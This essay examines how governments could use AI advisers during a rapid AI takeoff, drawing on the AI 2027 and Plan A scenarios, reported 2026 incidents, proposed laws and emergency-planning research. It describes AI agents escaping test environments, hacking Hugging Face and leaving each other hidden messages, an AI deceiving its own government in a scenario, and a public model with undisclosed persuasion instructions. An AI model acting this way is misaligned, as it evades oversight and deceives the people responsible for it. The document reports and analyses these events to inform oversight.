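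In February 2028 the leaders ask Safer-3, which is better than top experts at nearly everything, how to deal with China. Its copies have already prepared reports on the 100 questions they expect leaders to ask. Safer-3 sets out three strategies. The United States could do nothing and let China overtake it, race until it can overpower China, or make a deal that gives both sides most of what they want. Like many lists of options written by people, this one places a deal between two extremes. Safer-3 also warns that racing could lead to nuclear war, and thinks more time would reduce the risk of losing control of later AI. The president talks to his advisers and the committee, and decides to race.

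The leader in this scenario has a capable, honest adviser and several months to decide, but he still chooses the most dangerous option. He avoids the consequences because a treaty follows in July. Even so, the scenario suggests that better advice may not be enough, since a leader can understand a warning and still decide to take the risk.

The safeguards also weaken within months. By April, AI systems have written most of the evidence that the next model, Safer-4, is safe. The human researchers can no longer keep up, and some beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. At a summit in June, some American negotiators wear earpieces to hear Safer-4's advice, and in practice the AIs on both sides steer the talks.

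Safer-4 turns out to be aligned. When China's AI secretly approaches it with an offer, it reports the whole discussion to the White House. China's AI is misaligned and gives its own government a false account of the negotiations, even though it had passed Chinese officials' tests for trustworthiness. The two governments rely on their advisers in much the same way, and the US is lucky that its adviser is aligned.

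In both endings, AI systems in government handle job losses "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", and politicians become unusually generous to people without work. A voter or minister in 2028 therefore could not tell from the AI's results which ending they were in.

Congress has little influence in either version. It issues subpoenas after the leak, and in the slowdown ending it pays some compensation to people who have lost their jobs. When the opposition's presidential candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. The committee gives both major parties equal access to AI campaign advice, partly because its members fear whistleblowers. The public version of Safer-4 also has undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. In this ending, a small group of people keeps control of AI, and most others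 have little say in how it is used.

### Plan A and a world of many advisers

Plan A would give governments much more time. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They monitor each other's data centres, make AI research public and let companies in many countries catch up. They gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

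*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, gives general readers the most detailed description of Plan A's AI advisers. In the scenario, today's AI forecasters develop into a wide range of advisers that voters, politicians and journalists use to judge where a policy would lead. People come to trust the advisers, which argue convincingly that some policies will go well and that the alternatives lead to mass poverty or worse. Their advice gives governments the political will to take the scenario's boldest measures.

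These advisers would be easier to check than Agent-5. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo compares published information about each AI's training to the ingredient label on food. People could see what values a company had built in and choose a competitor's product. He expects people to keep up with events only partly. They would still think at their usual speed, but their assistants would think about 100 times faster, so society would change at a rate somewhere in between.

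However, the advisers come too late to help with the first and hardest decision, because leaders have to sign the 2029 agreement before most of this technology exists. The scenario handles this by giving the United States a wise president. The scenario also needs AI that is good at predicting a policy's effects, which is still a weakness of AI forecasters. If that weakness persists into the 2030s, advisers could confidently agree on policies whose effects none of them can predict.

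Plan A still ends with AI taking over some functions of government. Once people are very sure that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons, and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. A president would still make everyday decisions, but if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI would refuse. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one member of the team went further, writing that people "should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point", but conceded that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophy for this to work.

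The division between layers is clearer than most proposals for keeping people in charge because it specifies which decisions people would make and which the AI would make. But people would keep the policy layer only because the AI allowed it. If they had misjudged its aims, they would find out after giving up the means to resist. In AI 2027, a committee makes that mistake within weeks. Plan A allows more than a decade of tests before anyone can make it, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

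According to 80,000 Hours, the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan is carried out. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

### Slow progress, and players who make their own choices

Some scenarios have no takeoff. The European think tank Centre for Future Generations includes one in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, where organisations can use AI for important work only after a lot of customisation, security checks and staff training. Change is gradual, and investors lose interest in funding ever larger training facilities. A government in that future has time to deliberate, but its AI advisers are less capable.

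If slow progress is possible, governments should be careful about measures that make sense only in a fast takeoff, such as emergency powers with no end date. Staff training and security checks are safer investments, because officials would need both whether progress was fast or slow.

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combined six important and highly uncertain factors in different ways to produce the five contrasting futures in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Five scenarios cannot cover every possibility, since even two outcomes per factor would give 64 combinations, but they can show officials whether a policy works only in the future they expect. CFG also used a structured process and drew on existing research into AI trends and risks. Sets of scenarios like these are better for testing a policy under different conditions, while AI 2027 is better for following a chain of decisions,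 because each event leads to the next.

Games differ from written stories in that several people with different aims choose what happens. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies. In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 sessions over four years. They reported that races between players tended to make the situation less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them hold, and cyberattacks or unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

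These findings make a treaty like the one in AI 2027 look possible but fragile. Facilitators observed people who knew that nobody would die, so the findings do not measure how often real agreements would fail. They are also mainly about races and cooperation, not AI advice. Facilitators could usefully give some teams an AI adviser that is honest except about one subject, and record how many teams notice before losing control of the game.

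### Criticism of the leaders and the politics

The leaders in these scenarios are not very realistic. In AI 2027's race ending, the president turns down a treaty in a single sentence, with no visible argument from his diplomats. Alexander writes that, by design, the United States makes only good decisions in Plan A, while other countries behave naturally and try to cheat when that would benefit them. This is fair in a recommendation, since a plan has to assume that somebody carries it out, but it means that Plan A offers no evidence about how American leaders would behave if the advice were unwelcome or an election were close.

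Both scenarios include little detail about domestic politics, as members of the team partly acknowledge. In *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, Larsen (2026) describes American governance as particularly uncertain because it is a social and political question outside the team's main expertise.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with what happened. Most of the technical predictions came true, including the rise of chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. The political ones mostly failed. AI propaganda did not surge as much as Kokotajlo had feared, and the internet did not split into separate versions for different ideologies.

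AI 2027's technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it expected China to bring its AI companies together by mid-2026, and in December DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly shape what happens with AI, so past success at forecasting technology is becoming a less useful guide. The events in AI 2027 that matter most for AI advice are political ones, such as the committee's vote, the president's refusal and the public's reaction. Its team has shown less ability to predict events like these than to predict technical progress.

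A scenario may also feature a close vote by ten people because a story needs a clear turning point. A real government might gradually reach the same position through dozens of small approvals that nobody remembers as a decision, and officials watching for one dramatic meeting could miss the change.

### What a scenario can and cannot show

AI 2027 describes how officials might lose control without a robot army or a coup, which many people find hard to imagine. In the scenario, officials mostly follow the law, sign every order and get what they asked for. To reject this sequence, a critic has to identify a step that could not happen, such as Agent-5 deceiving every tool that people use to inspect it, which is more productive than arguing about whether the whole idea sounds like science fiction.

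A scenario cannot show how likely its sequence of events is. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. Readers tend to overestimate this chance because details make a story more convincing. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and asked others how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

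When AI 2027 was published, it gave 2027 as the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though its median estimates were somewhat later. It said the progress it described for 2027 could easily be about five times slower or faster. It compared predicting the strategy of AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Having two endings does not imply that they are equally likely, and the 6–4 vote in the scenario is not an estimate of how a real committee would divide.

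A famous scenario could also mislead leaders in a real crisis. 80,000 Hours reports that millions of people have read AI 2027, including US Vice President JD Vance. Hermann expected leaders with little information to fall back on imperfect analogies, and a vivid story could serve as one. An official who remembered Agent-4 might mistake an ordinary software fault for a conspiracy, or feel safe because a dangerous model did not behave like Agent-4.

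Scenarios are most useful for finding missing plans. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Larsen similarly thinks a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties if nobody has ever worked through it in concrete detail. The shutdown system in AI 2027, for example, sounds sensible, but nobody uses it when suspicious signs appear.

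A government could write out the data-centre example hour by hour in the same way. At two in the morning, the AI system reports that a model may be escaping. One official has to wake the head of government, another has to find an engineer who can disconnect the site, and a lawyer has to say whether the government may order the disconnection. If the writers cannot name the engineer or the law, they have found a gap in the government's preparations, even if the rest of the scenario is unlikely.

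## How ready governments are to use frontier AI in a crisis

Suppose the plan works as written, and at two in the morning the right official learns that a model may be escaping. To use AI well from then on, the government needs five things:

- the strongest models, running on computers secure enough for secret information
- staff who can use the models and question what they produce
- legal authority to act
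- a plan that the people involved have rehearsed
- a fallback in case the model or its supplier fails

No government appeared to have all five by December 2026. The United States was home to most of the leading AI companies but had no law designed for such an emergency. The European Union had a law but was home to few of the companies. Britain had a strong testing institute. China published too little for outsiders to judge its readiness.

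### How quickly governments learned of the 2026 AI hacks

The nearest thing to a real test came in the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own dates, which make up most of the first half of this timeline:

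| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent first reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents crash an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and the agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
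| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it links them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | The White House is monitoring the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley is investigating OpenAI |
| 29 September | The White House announces an executive order and an accord with AI companies |
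| 14 October | News breaks that the EU has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information |
| 2 December | A committee of the House of Representatives holds a hearing |

The alert that exposed the agents came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI then took only two days to find the connection and tell the public. Two days later, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported the first known response from the White House. Monitoring may have been the right response by then, because Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. But it came 12 days after the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. If the agents had been copying themselves abroad, officials would have had little left to disconnect, unless someone had warned them privately.

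OpenAI's first attempt at containment also failed. The leaders handling the July incident did not know that agents had been using the crashed service to leave each other messages, so they fixed the service and resumed testing. A government could make the same mistake if it treated an escape as an ordinary software fault. The agents also acted much faster than any cabinet could. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

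The public learned of other incidents much later. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, gives dates for several:

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
| Agents of uncertain origin try to hack a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 and 111 days |
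| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. Google confirmed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, and Canada learned of the attempts on its site from Transluce, an independent research group. Ortutay lists no case in which a government found the agents first.

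Part of the delay was innocent, because companies found some of the incidents only by searching old records. Anthropic found three by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Most of the incidents also did little damage. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the December hearing that the hacks "trace back to human decisions", since people had designed the test environments and supervised the tests (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). If he is right, more careful testing would prevent many repeats, but governments would still depend on companies for the first warning of any others.

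### Access to models, and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Officials need a different kind of access to use a model in their work than to test it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump issued an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing shows officials what a model can do, but it doesn't let a cabinet office give the model a secret intelligence report and ask what it means. The government would also need secure computers that can run the model and a contract that settles what officials may do with it.

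The Pentagon had such a contract with Anthropic, signed in July 2025 and worth $200 million, but lost the use of it. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances against its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The talks failed, and in February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

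Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from carrying out national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

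Both sides had reason to worry about depending on the other. An army that plans its operations around a closed model relies on the company's goodwill, because an update could change what the model will do. Anthropic would have had little control over Claude once the Pentagon could use it for any lawful purpose. But the court's reasoning would apply to any company that sells a closed model. OpenAI or Google could also redesign a model, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model would only change which company the Pentagon depends on.

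The designation could be harmful in an emergency, because Anthropic and OpenAI make the two leading models and the Pentagon has barred itself from using Anthropic's. If OpenAI's model were escaping, defence officials would have to reverse or work around their own decision before they could get a second opinion from Claude.

### A fallback when the model or its supplier fails

In an AI crisis, a supplier could rightly shut down a model that a government was already using for advice, and officials would lose it when they had the most questions to ask. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that was mainly responsible. In late September, it paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

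A contract with a second supplier helps only if the government has already installed the model on secure systems and trained people to use it. Another option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. For example, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first account of the incident that when its staff contacted Hugging Face, the company had already begun containing and investigating the attack with the help of its own open-source models.

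Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but a model kept in reserve only has to be good enough to search logs, translate messages and check another model's claims. Officials also need to be able to work without any AI for a few hours, in case malicious agents have reached the government's own network. There is little public evidence that any government keeps such a reserve or practises working without AI.

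### Staff who can question the model

Britain has the clearest public evidence of government staff who can find dangerous AI behaviour themselves instead of relying on a company's description. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had behaved deceptively and harmfully in its tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*). On the same day, the institute and OpenAI disclosed that more AI agents had escaped their tests, including one that faked identities to plant malware (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). It is less clear whether a prime minister could reach one of these staff in the middle of the night, or whether they have practised explaining an uncertain finding to someone who must act on it.

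US Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the Trump administration in October to ask for stricter testing of AI models, including tests of whether they can escape test environments. In the same letter, they asked for new safety standards and more use of AI in defence against hackers (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The letter shows that senators from both parties thought federal agencies were doing too little, but it doesn't show how many qualified people those agencies had.

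Good staff are not enough if their findings don't reach the people in charge. OpenAI had full access to its own logs and some of the world's leading experts on its models. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but this knowledge did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July incident. To reach a head of government, the same warning would have to pass from a company through an agency and a ministry.

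### Legal authority in the United States

As of December 2026, no American law dealt specifically with stopping a dangerous frontier model. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote by mid-September. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new term begins in January 2027 must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and have promised investigations and new rules.

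*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Emergency orders to halt a model, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
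| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No advanced model may be released without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in the most serious incident of 2026, so neither a release licence nor the 30-day review in Trump's June order would have covered it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

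The SAFE AI Act's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, while the forecasters at the AI Futures Project think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If the length of task that models can finish alone kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. A new regulator needs some time to hire people and write standards, but an 18-month delay is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' own sense of urgency.

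The commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt a model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as a targeted power for serious and immediate dangers, which is close to what the data-centre example requires. But if the evaluators inside companies are among the delayed measures, then for the first 18 months the secretary would have to decide whether to use this power with little information beyond what the companies chose to share. The Act is still a draft, with one Republican sponsor.

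Some Republicans would rather use existing laws. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison pointed to statutes on hacking, fraud and theft, and asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. That delay is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one against a general power to order a halt. The main hacking law also fits these cases badly. Johnson explains that it requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and in many of the incidents nobody had asked the agents to break in. Even where existing laws apply, they mostly punish people afterwards. A president could try to stretch a general emergency power to cover a data centre, but a court might not rule on it until the crisis was over.

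### Voluntary agreements with AI companies

For now, the United States relies on cooperation with AI companies. A week before its September accord with them, Trump was still citing competition with China to defend his hands-off approach to AI regulation (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The White House then announced the accord, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

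On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on their first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by their boards. This arrangement is much faster than legislation and gives a few senior officials regular contact with the people they would have to call in an emergency.

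But the accord is not binding. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), argues that voluntary commitments constrain companies only as far as the companies allow. This limit matters most when a government would need to force a company to stop, because a company that agrees with the government will usually stop by itself.

### Legal authority in Europe, Britain and China

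The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The EU's first use of these powers has been slow by the standards of a crisis. The Commission's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's hacks insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The office sent formal questions in October, roughly three months after the Hugging Face breach, and was still assessing the answers in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

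The companies could also contest the Commission's authority. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Even if that argument succeeds, taking a model off the European market would not stop it from running in a data centre in Texas. The EU's powers are better suited to making companies take precautions than to stopping an escape.

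Britain can act faster within its own borders. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations before Parliament votes on them, and in 2025 Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a day. But most frontier models run on computers abroad, where neither emergency regulations nor a new law would help much.

China's government would probably have less trouble ordering a domestic company to stop, since it already requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, noted in 2025 that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. But a mention in a plan is weak evidence of readiness. Outsiders don't know whether officials have practised the plan, or whether a local manager would dare to report an AI's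 escape promptly.

### Rehearsals by governments and by AI companies

Governments have practised some parts of an AI emergency. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It later published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. This preparation would help with the first phone calls after a hack, but much less with a president's decision about whether to shut down a data centre on an AI system's advice. No government appears to have published the results of an exercise on such a decision.

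*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would react after a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely event is a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

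The planners assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut AI down but would struggle to do so. Congress might not understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI investment, and people can already download many open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. Some politicians want to require a kill switch for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. One Democratic aide was more hopeful, noting that the parties had cooperated during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

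The companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives don't expect regulation to pass soon, but they want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. Legislators need to learn about AI, and the companies know a great deal about it, but if only the companies have rehearsed, the first detailed options a leader sees may come from the industry that caused the emergency. Legislators could reduce this risk by asking to join the drills or by having outside experts write competing plans.

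### Adopting AI too slowly or too soon

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI and should adopt it faster. If the gap keeps growing, officials may be unable to respond to dangers that AI creates or to oversee companies that are far better equipped. Slow adoption could also lead the government to adopt AI recklessly in an emergency, when it will have no time to test it.

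Vaintrob also warned that hasty adoption could leave a government with a system that gives unsafe advice, lets its supplier or an insider manipulate the government, or intensifies a race with other countries. She therefore favoured steps that make adoption faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and modernising old computer systems. She also wanted people outside government to build tools and expertise that officials could use if the government failed to prepare.

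In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a leader could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation is normally needed to seize power. They recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against such uses and check models for hidden loyalties. This complicates the Pentagon's demand for access for all lawful purposes, because a model that refuses some orders may be harder to use in a coup, even though it is less dependable in a war.

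Waiting to adopt AI carries risks, because officials will use it whether or not their government approves. Sweden's prime minister has consulted it, and some British parliamentary statements appear to contain undisclosed AI text. In an emergency, an official without an approved system might paste secret information into an ordinary chatbot, and the government would have no record of what the chatbot advised.

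The 2026 hacks are evidence against adopting agents that can act on government networks. OpenAI lost control of agents on a network its own engineers had built and were supposed to be monitoring. A ministry with older systems and fewer specialists would probably do worse. A model that can only read documents and write briefings can still mislead a leader, but it has far fewer ways to cause an incident itself. Governments have good reason to adopt that kind of system soon, and to wait for better safeguards before letting agents change records, send orders or control equipment.

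Even the safer kind takes time to introduce, because officials have to negotiate a contract, approve the model for secret information and learn where it makes mistakes. If a takeoff begins in 2027, a government that starts only after the first serious emergency will probably have to choose between a system it hasn't tested and no system at all.

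## Ways to decide quickly and keep humans responsible

A government can do much of its thinking about an AI emergency before one starts, while it still has time to hear objections. The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry made the general case for this in her book *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). She disagrees with governments' frequent claim that an emergency leaves no time for ordinary deliberation. "Thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible," she told an interviewer, in a passage reprinted in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011). In her view, people act well in an emergency if they have already deliberated about it together and practised what to do.

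*Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) describes Scarry's main examples. People who have learned CPR can help a stranger whose heart has stopped without waiting for an expert. Communities in Saskatchewan, Canada, have contracts to help each other in floods, fires and droughts. The contracts specify who brings what, so that people don't all bring shovels when they also need rope. Switzerland supports nuclear shelters for all its inhabitants. The United States built shelters for its leaders without consulting the public, so a president trying to reach one might need drivers in a traffic jam to make way, though they had never agreed to do so.

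Heart attacks and floods happen often, so planners know what to prepare for. Honig contrasts them with the AIDS crisis, which was unexpected and unprecedented. An AI takeoff would be too. Officials can settle in advance who decides, what evidence would count, which step comes first and who must agree to the next one, even though they can't settle whether to halt a particular model.

### Checklists and practice

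Medicine has the best experiments on preparing for emergencies. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* (Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 hospital teams in simulated crises during surgery. The teams missed 29.8% of the critical steps when working from memory, 18.3% with a paper checklist and 15.1% with one shown in a headset.

A checklist is not always enough. Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, ran 100 simulated emergencies at Swedish primary care centres, and access to checklists made almost no difference. The main obstacle was that staff did not know their own equipment. They used an adrenalin injector incorrectly on 28 of 37 occasions, often by leaving the cap on or holding it upside down. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds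 in the first emergency to 96 in the second, probably because teams had practised with the equipment in between. A cabinet office could have the same trouble, even with an excellent plan, if nobody on duty had ever logged in to the secure AI system.

Governments can also practise passing on warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a government project to build AI that matches people at all intellectual work. One model for them is an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time the intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a test message in under ten minutes. A similar channel could have carried a report of what one OpenAI team saw its agents doing in late May 2026, if someone on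 the team had recognised it as urgent.

### Triggers agreed in advance

An advance trigger commits a government to a particular action once a measurable sign appears, so officials don't spend the first days arguing about whether to act. The United Nations tried this with floods in Bangladesh in July 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two triggers. On 4 July, a forecast of high water ten days ahead started the preparations, such as phoning households to check their details. On 11 July, a five-day forecast triggered the release of the money. The World Food Programme began paying three days later, just before the flood peaked, and 23,434 households received enough for about two weeks' food. In the 2019 floods, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the peak.

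Pople and colleagues found that households that received the money were 62% less likely to later recall going a whole day without eating during the flood than households with no active account at the payment company. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap.

The World Bank's pandemic insurance worked much less well. It paid out only when seven conditions held at once, including growth in reported cases over a 12-week period. Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* reports that COVID-19 did not meet all seven until mid-April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. By then, 59 of the world's poorest countries had reported cases. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* explains that the designers could have made the insurance pay out early, and sometimes unnecessarily, but chose to wait for certainty.

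A step that does little harm in a false alarm can have a sensitive trigger, while a drastic step needs much stronger evidence. Suppose halting an AI project for a day does 1 unit of harm but prevents 50 units if the danger is real. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%, even if the great majority of alarms are false. A step that does 25 units of harm to prevent the same loss needs a chance above 50%.

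A person can also act as a trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of a project's technical staff halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The employee would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve each extension. The officer who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk the officer out of halting the run. A saboteur could abuse this power, but would need a superior's agreement to stop work for long.

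### Reversible steps and a minimum time for irreversible ones

Halting a training run leaves other options open, as Kennedy's blockade of Cuba did. Developers save copies of a model during training and can usually restart from the latest one. But nobody can take back a model's weights after publishing them, and a government that has given an AI system control of its weapons may be unable to reverse that either.

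For acts like these, a law could set a minimum time, such as 72 hours, between a formal proposal and the order. As a related safeguard, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a project's board could approve reversible steps by a simple majority but would need a larger majority for steps that may be irreversible. The evidence for a minimum time comes mostly from historical cases, such as the Cuban missile crisis. No experiment appears to have tested one on a government.

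A minimum waiting time would do harm if it delayed an emergency measure. If a model is copying itself abroad, each hour of waiting may also cause irreversible damage, so the rule should not apply to orders that only stop or disconnect something. Officials could also evade the rule by dividing an irreversible act into steps that each look reversible, much like the mobilisations of 1914. Before each step, they could ask how hard it would be to undo a week later.

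### Briefings from rival teams

A delay is useful only if someone uses it to look for mistakes. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) summarises Alexander George's proposal that leaders hear from advocates of different options. George thought each side needed similar resources, because otherwise the side with more staff and better access would usually win. He also wanted a neutral official to make sure the leader heard every side fairly. Irving Janis suggested a simpler version, in which one adviser's job is to criticise whatever the group agrees on.

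The usual comparison is between two decisions about Vietnam. In 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower had officials with different views debate in front of him before he decided not to send ground troops. In 1965, Lyndon Johnson discouraged debate and escalated the war. Eisenhower's method looks better, but he faced a different situation, so his method may not explain the result.

With AI, a small team can now prepare a full case for a rival briefing in an afternoon. But if one team has a stronger model, its case may be more persuasive without being more correct. The neutral official could have the teams swap models halfway through to see whether the arguments change. Rival briefings also fail when the leader has already decided and only pretends to listen. An adviser whose job is to object is especially easy to ignore, because everyone expects the objection.

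### The arithmetic of second opinions

Asking several advisers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Now suppose half of each adviser's errors have a shared cause, such as a falsified log that all three have read. This cause misleads all of them 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps the total at 10%. The chance of a wrong majority is then

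0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

The shared cause also changes what agreement means:

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
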